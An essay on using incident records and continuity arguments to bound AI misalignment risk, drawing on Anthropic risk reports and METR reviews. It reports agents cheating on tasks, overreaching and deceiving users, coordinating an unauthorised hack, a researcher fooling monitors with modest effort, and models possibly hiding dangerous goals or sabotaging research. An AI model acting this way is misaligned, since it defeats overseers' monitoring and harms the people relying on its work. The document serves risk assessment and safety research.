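Minor incidents are much more common than disasters, so an analyst might try to estimate the rate of disasters from them. This works if severity follows a stable pattern. Suppose 1,000 incidents a year each did at least \$1 million of damage, and every tenfold increase in damage made incidents ten times rarer. The analyst would then expect one incident a year that did at least \$1 billion of damage. If incidents became 30 times rarer at each step, the analyst would expect about one every 27 years. Small errors in the pattern therefore grow quickly as the analyst extends it to events that nobody has observed.

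METR's catalogue is the closest thing to a severity scale for AI agents. It scores each incident by how far the agent went beyond its instructions and how much it deceived people, and sorts both scores into four tiers according to the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved some overreach and some deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs in any of the incidents.

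Continuing the series 44, 25, 5, 0 would not give a reliable estimate of the chance of something worse. METR chose the incidents partly because they were interesting, so the proportions reflect its selection. The tiers also have no common unit, such as dollars or deaths, so nobody can fit a line through them and extend it.

Precursors can help in another way if a disaster requires several things to go wrong in turn. Suppose agents attempt something forbidden in 40 out of a million tasks, and someone stops every attempt. The attempt rate is 40 in a million. By the rule of three, the share of attempts that succeed is at most about $3/40$. Multiplying these gives

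$$\frac{40}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{3}{40} = \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

which is exactly the bound that the million tasks would have given if nobody had counted the attempts. The 40 cancels out. Precursors tighten the bound only when there is separate evidence about what happens after an attempt. If the company also staged 3,000 realistic attempts and its monitors stopped every one, the share that succeed would be below 0.1% and the bound would fall to about 4 in 100 million.

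A METR researcher ran a small version of this test inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read much of a model's reasoning. METR therefore judged that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. That judgement depends on models continuing to reason in text that people can read, so it doesn't automatically apply to a successor that reasons differently.

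The most serious doubt is whether minor and severe incidents have the same causes. When they do, the minor ones give useful warning of the severe ones. Before its July incidents, Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same recklessness, for instance when Mythos Preview used low-level access to other programs to search for users' credentials. Those earlier incidents indicated the kind of failure but were a poor guide to its severity, and Anthropic's testing before release didn't show that failures as severe as those in July were possible.

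The incidents in METR's records mostly involve agents that broke rules to finish a hard task or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An analyst could reasonably use these incidents to predict worse accidents of the same sort, such as an agent that destroys a hospital's records while trying to pass a test. They provide much less evidence about an agent that is waiting for a chance to gain power, because such an agent would have reason to avoid minor incidents.

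Incidents can also become more severe in new ways. Each of Anthropic's four test incidents involved a single agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Studies of single agents, however careful, would have provided no data on how often a group would do this.

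## How company risk reports use the record

Before a company deploys a new model, it has to judge from tests, logs and incidents how dangerous the model is. Anthropic has published several of these judgements as risk reports. Each report relies partly on a continuity argument, which is the argument that a new model is probably safe in some respect because similar earlier models, made in similar ways, were.

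Anthropic applies the argument to one danger, which its early reports call sabotage. A company might let a model write much of its code and do much of its research, and the model might use that access in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it could distort the results of safety research or alter training data to give its successor bad aims. Their definition excludes harm that people deliberately use a model to cause.

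| Report | Main models assessed | Anthropic's rating of this risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

### The premises of the continuity argument

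The clearest version is in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows.

1. If an earlier model had consistently pursued a dangerous goal, people would have seen warning signs, because the model could not have hidden the goal reliably.
2. People used the earlier models very widely, sometimes for high-stakes work, and saw no such signs.
3. So the earlier models had no dangerous goal of this kind.
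4. Anthropic trained the new model in a similar way, and it isn't dramatically more capable.
5. So the new model probably has no such goal either.

Anthropic states that this reasoning cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. The conclusion also covers only goals that a model pursues across many situations. Anthropic considers its case weaker against a model that behaves dangerously only in rare circumstances, since testers may never create those circumstances.

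The argument from a clean record depends on the claim that earlier models couldn't hide a dangerous goal, because a model that could hide one would also have produced a clean record. Anthropic supports this claim partly with tests in which it tried to make Opus 4.5 scheme. The model schemed too clumsily to escape notice, but a model concealing its skill would also have looked clumsy.

In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave two replies to this worry. Models had become more reliable gradually, so a deceptive one would have had to go quickly from being unreliable to faking unreliability. It would also have gained little by looking incompetent, since people would then trust it with less. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disputes the second reply, arguing that a misaligned model might want to mislead researchers about the trend while it waited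 for a more capable version. The first reply is stronger because it doesn't require guessing what a deceptive model would want.

The table illustrates how the premises combine by giving the chance that the new model has a dangerous goal, given its predecessor's clean record. It assumes there was a 10% chance that the earlier model had such a goal. It also assumes that the new model either has the same aims as the earlier one or, if the changes in training gave it different aims, has its own 10% chance of a dangerous goal.

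| Chance that a dangerous goal in the earlier model would have shown | If there is a 95% chance that aims carry over | If there is a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% |

The record greatly lowers the estimated risk only when both premises are strong, and rising capability can weaken both. A large jump in capability makes the new model less like the old one. When that new model later becomes the predecessor, its clean record is weaker evidence because it could have hidden more. Even if the earlier model could have hidden nothing, the middle column would not fall below 0.5%, because a predecessor's record contains no evidence about what the new training changed.

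Anthropic also points out that someone could tamper with the training data. Two equally capable models trained by the same method might then have very different aims, and no amount of experience with the first would reveal the difference.

### Why the pilot left out most of the record

In the pilot report, Anthropic excluded most of what it had learned from Opus 4 after release because it wanted reasoning that it could readily apply to later models with similar abilities. A company deciding whether to release a model can't use an argument that requires months of that model's public use. Anthropic took its deployment evidence mainly from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4. Anthropic's staff and outside researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for worrying aims in that model.

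It made an exception for evidence about the tests themselves. If Opus 4 had behaved in use much as the tests predicted, that would be a reason to trust the same kind of test on a later model. After the release, Anthropic ran newer tests, which mostly agreed with the earlier ones. The most concerning new finding was that Opus 4 could encourage simulated users who had serious delusions. The results before release had looked good largely because the model pushed back early in a conversation, but it became less reliable when the simulated user kept insisting.

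Anthropic didn't think this failure was relevant to sabotage, but it shows how a test can be accurate about the first few minutes of a conversation and wrong about the next hour. Checking tests against experience is probably the best use of a deployment record, because the method, rather than a model's character, carries over to later models. The method could still fail if a later model recognised the tests.

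The pilot report concedes in a footnote that post-deployment behaviour would provide no evidence if a model had dangerous goals but had not yet found a situation where acting on them made sense, a scenario Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Anthropic dismissed this possibility for the models of 2025 because it would have required "implausibly strong situational awareness" and complex reasoning. That judgement relied on the models' limited capabilities, so Anthropic needs to reassess it for each more capable model.

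Anthropic decided that the pilot's conclusions covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, both of which had shown signs of evaluation awareness during the later stages of the external review.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, partly because of experience with previous models. It thought Opus 4 might in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, but considered this unlikely. It also asked Anthropic to specify how much of its confidence came from continuity with previous models and how much from test results. Without that breakdown, a reader can't tell how much to revise the conclusion if the continuity argument fails.

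### The limits Anthropic set for Opus 4.6

By February 2026 Anthropic was relying more directly on continuity between models. It argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have a dangerous goal because it was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capability. Anthropic considered a slightly misaligned model more plausible than a dramatically different one, and thought its tests would probably have caught slight misalignment.

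The report also lists circumstances that would cast doubt on its reasoning for a later model unless Anthropic investigated further. This list is the closest thing in AI to the statement of operating limits that the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted for rocket equipment. The more specific entries include the following.

| What the reasoning relies on | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Abilities close to those of Opus 4.6 | A gain in reasoning worth at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace |
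| Gradual growth in training | Five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or gains equal to a fivefold increase in computing power |
| Limited skill at covert harm | A score above 60% on a test of completing a harmful side task unnoticed |
| Many people able to observe the model | Use in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see what it does |

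Anthropic's pilot report had also included the condition that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. METR objected to Anthropic leaving this condition out of the new list, because another company might have weaker safeguards and so give the model more opportunity for sabotage.

The thresholds are judgements, and nobody has shown that comparing a model with its predecessor is safe when it was trained with four times as many episodes but not with six times as many. Still, outsiders can ask whether a new model has crossed them. The Mythos Preview update two months later had no such list. Anthropic said only that it was likely to redo its analysis for training runs that could plausibly change the overall assessment.

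### METR's doubts about Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* supported Anthropic's overall rating but not all of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had privately given METR details of how the training of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed. Based on these details and its own measurements, METR thought the changes were plausibly too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR classed this as a minor issue, meaning one very unlikely to change the main conclusion, and still agreed that Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to produce a model with a dangerous goal.

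Some behaviour had changed noticeably between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When METR measured how long a task each model could complete, it found that Opus 4.5 cheated in five runs and Opus 4.6 in 19. On a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5. METR warned that neither comparison was rigorous, because it had tested the two models with different equipment or methods. But Anthropic had reported no significant increase in this sort of behaviour except when the model operated a computer through its screen.

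Cheating on a programming task weakens the idea that a model's aims stay nearly fixed from one version to the next, though it isn't a plan to seize power and METR didn't treat it as one. METR also suspected that if Anthropic's assessment had missed these failures, it might have missed others, some more severe.

METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide a dangerous goal from Anthropic's assessment. The assessment relied on artificial scenarios, which a model might recognise as artificial. Anthropic had also found that when models were told to complete suspicious side tasks, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at doing so unnoticed. METR's preliminary results suggested that even Opus 4.5 might sometimes evade monitoring when it worked without written reasoning. The continuity argument depends on the claim because the predecessor's clean record is informative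 only if the predecessor couldn't hide such a goal.

One piece of deployment evidence did reassure METR, which wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents" or dramatic new displays of capability. This evidence comes from Opus 4.6 itself, so it doesn't require assuming that earlier models' records carry over. It also helped with one of METR's main complaints, that Anthropic had provided very little evidence to put an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Many users would have had a chance to find any startling ability the model had.

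But a few weeks is short compared with the roughly three to seven months that Anthropic's own testing incidents took to come to light. Suppose a serious problem takes four months to surface on average, with a constant chance of surfacing each day. The probability of seeing nothing in the first four weeks is then about 79%, so four clean weeks lower the odds of such a problem by only about a fifth. They would lower the odds by less if the model were waiting for a better opportunity.

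Anthropic had the right to veto publication of this review, an arrangement METR hopes to avoid in future. A veto makes a favourable review weaker evidence, since readers might never have seen an unfavourable one. But Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared. METR reported that Anthropic's check led to only one change, the rewording of a minor point.

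Anthropic had claimed that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this claim. The claim might still have been correct. When the review came out, Anthropic had already been using the more capable Mythos Preview for at least a month.

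### A larger jump to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives the continuity argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors. Anthropic thought the argument still provided some evidence, because the two models were similar in the parts of development most relevant to alignment. It withheld some of the supporting details to protect its intellectual property, so outsiders cannot check how similar the models were.

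Anthropic now stated its premise about hiding explicitly. It believed that Opus 4.6 and earlier models could not reliably hide a dangerous goal across a high volume of use, including in high-stakes situations. Only a month earlier, METR had been unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide such a goal from Anthropic's tests. The claims differ slightly, because staying undetected through millions of real tasks is harder than passing a limited set of tests. Even so, the new report relied on what had been the least certain part of the earlier one.

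The update also describes Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model that Anthropic had released, yet it rates the risk as higher than for any previous model. Risk can rise even when the record shows behaviour improving from model to model. If a new model attempts something harmful half as often as the old one but is ten times as likely to succeed when it tries, the rate of successful attempts is five times as high. Anthropic concluded that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards just to keep the risk low.

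### The change from "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low", and Axios reports that it cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger thezvi explains that Anthropic's individual claims together still pointed to a very low risk from the kinds of misalignment it had analysed. It chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of those claims. That choice is sound because, as Ord and colleagues argued about the Large Hadron Collider, even a small chance that an analysis is badly wrong can add more risk than the analysis finds.

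The August report starts from the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. One mistake could therefore undermine all of those claims, which makes their agreement less reassuring than it looks. thezvi thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now but will become less likely to hold over time. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem, because it overlooked real break-ins in its own tests until a failure at OpenAI prompted it to look.

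Whether Model 2 was similar enough to earlier models depends on the measure. On an index of capability, it was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a lead that thezvi equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The second measure seems more relevant to sabotage of research, and the gap there is harder to dismiss.

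According to Axios, Anthropic also said in August that it was seeing signs of acceleration. This matters for continuity because, if progress speeds up, models released the same number of months apart will differ more. A company could keep the differences between successive models small only by assessing and releasing models more often, which would leave less time to learn from each one.

### Other ways to use deployment evidence

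Developers can also learn from the record without claiming that the next model will resemble the last. Barak describes OpenAI's iterative deployment as using what goes wrong with one model to make the next one safer. That works even if the two models are very different, provided that the fixes still apply. But the company can't work out how many faults remain from a list of those it has fixed. Google DeepMind needed no deployment record to test whether early Gemini models were able to self-proliferate. That kind of evidence no longer holds once a successor passes the test.

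A developer can turn the record into a test by taking conversations people had with an old model, removing personal details, and having the new model write the next reply. The prompts come from actual use, which makes them harder for the new model to identify as a test. The developer can also compare the two models on the same requests before anyone outside the company has used the new one.

A replay like this would probably catch common faults. If a million replayed conversations produced no instance of some harmful reply, the rule of three would put its rate below three in a million. At 900 billion prompts a year, though, that limit would still allow 2.7 million such replies. Old conversations also reflect what people asked of the old model, so they would contain few requests that only a more capable model could fulfil, and none of the situations that arise after a new agent takes an unexpected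 step. To replay an agent's work, the developer has to simulate the results of its actions, which gives the model a new clue that the setting is artificial.

### What the verbal ratings bound

Anthropic doesn't give a numerical limit for any of its ratings. In the pilot report, it explained that its staff didn't understand the possible routes to disaster well enough to agree on a precise probability. That's a respectable reason for not publishing a number, but without one, readers can't apply Kent's rule of asking whether they would accept the risk if it were exactly as high as the bound. One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and both could endorse the same report.

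Ratings such as "low" are also hard to combine. In August Anthropic expressed the risk from each kind of misalignment as the product of the chance that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that isn't prevented. thezvi observes that this formula is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure its parts. If the chance of occurrence and the share not prevented are both "low", their product is 1 in 100 if "low" means 10%, but 1 in 10,000 if it means 1%.

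Nor do the sabotage ratings refer directly to a catastrophe. In its company-wide report of February 2026, Anthropic explains that it is most concerned about sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a later global catastrophe, for example by half or more. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is otherwise 10%, and "very low" means a 1% chance that the present model raises it by half. The model then adds

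$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.0005,$$

or 1 in 2,000. If the chance is otherwise only 1%, the model adds 1 in 20,000. So even a reader who knew exactly what Anthropic meant by "very low" would need a view on how dangerous future AI is, which is the question that the deployment record was supposed to help answer.

Readers can use the ratings to compare risks. In the same February report, Anthropic rated the risk from entirely new chemical and biological weapons as low with substantial uncertainty, which was higher than its rating for sabotage at the time. The phrase "higher than for previous models" also shows the direction of change. But a risk could double several times and still be rated "very low", so a trend may not show up in the ratings. These are verbal estimates, and none of them is an upper bound at a stated confidence.

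### Use inside the company before any public record

Anthropic used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview internally before outsiders could use them. Adoption usually takes several days or weeks, and staff are especially likely to report odd behaviour during that time. This gives some protection, but the record is very short compared with that from an earlier model's public use.

The timing matters because a model could start contributing to a catastrophe before it had any public users. Anthropic listed eight ways Opus 4.6 might contribute to one, and six of them mainly involve Anthropic's own research, code or computers, which a model could reach before release. At that stage there would be no record of public deployment like the weeks that reassured METR, so the case for safety would have to rest on tests, safeguards and the continuity argument.

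A long public record would not completely fill the gap. We can learn a lot from public use about how a model treats its users, but rather less about what it would do with access to the systems that produce its successor. For example, a chatbot giving travel advice has no opportunity to tamper with Anthropic's training data.

Restricting a model's release also limits the evidence about its risks. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview to only a small group of outside customers, so it left risks from external use out of the April report. The restriction reduced those risks, but it also meant that fewer people could discover a problem before Anthropic trained the next model. Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, and without a release there will be no public evidence of the kind that raised METR's confidence in Opus 4.6.
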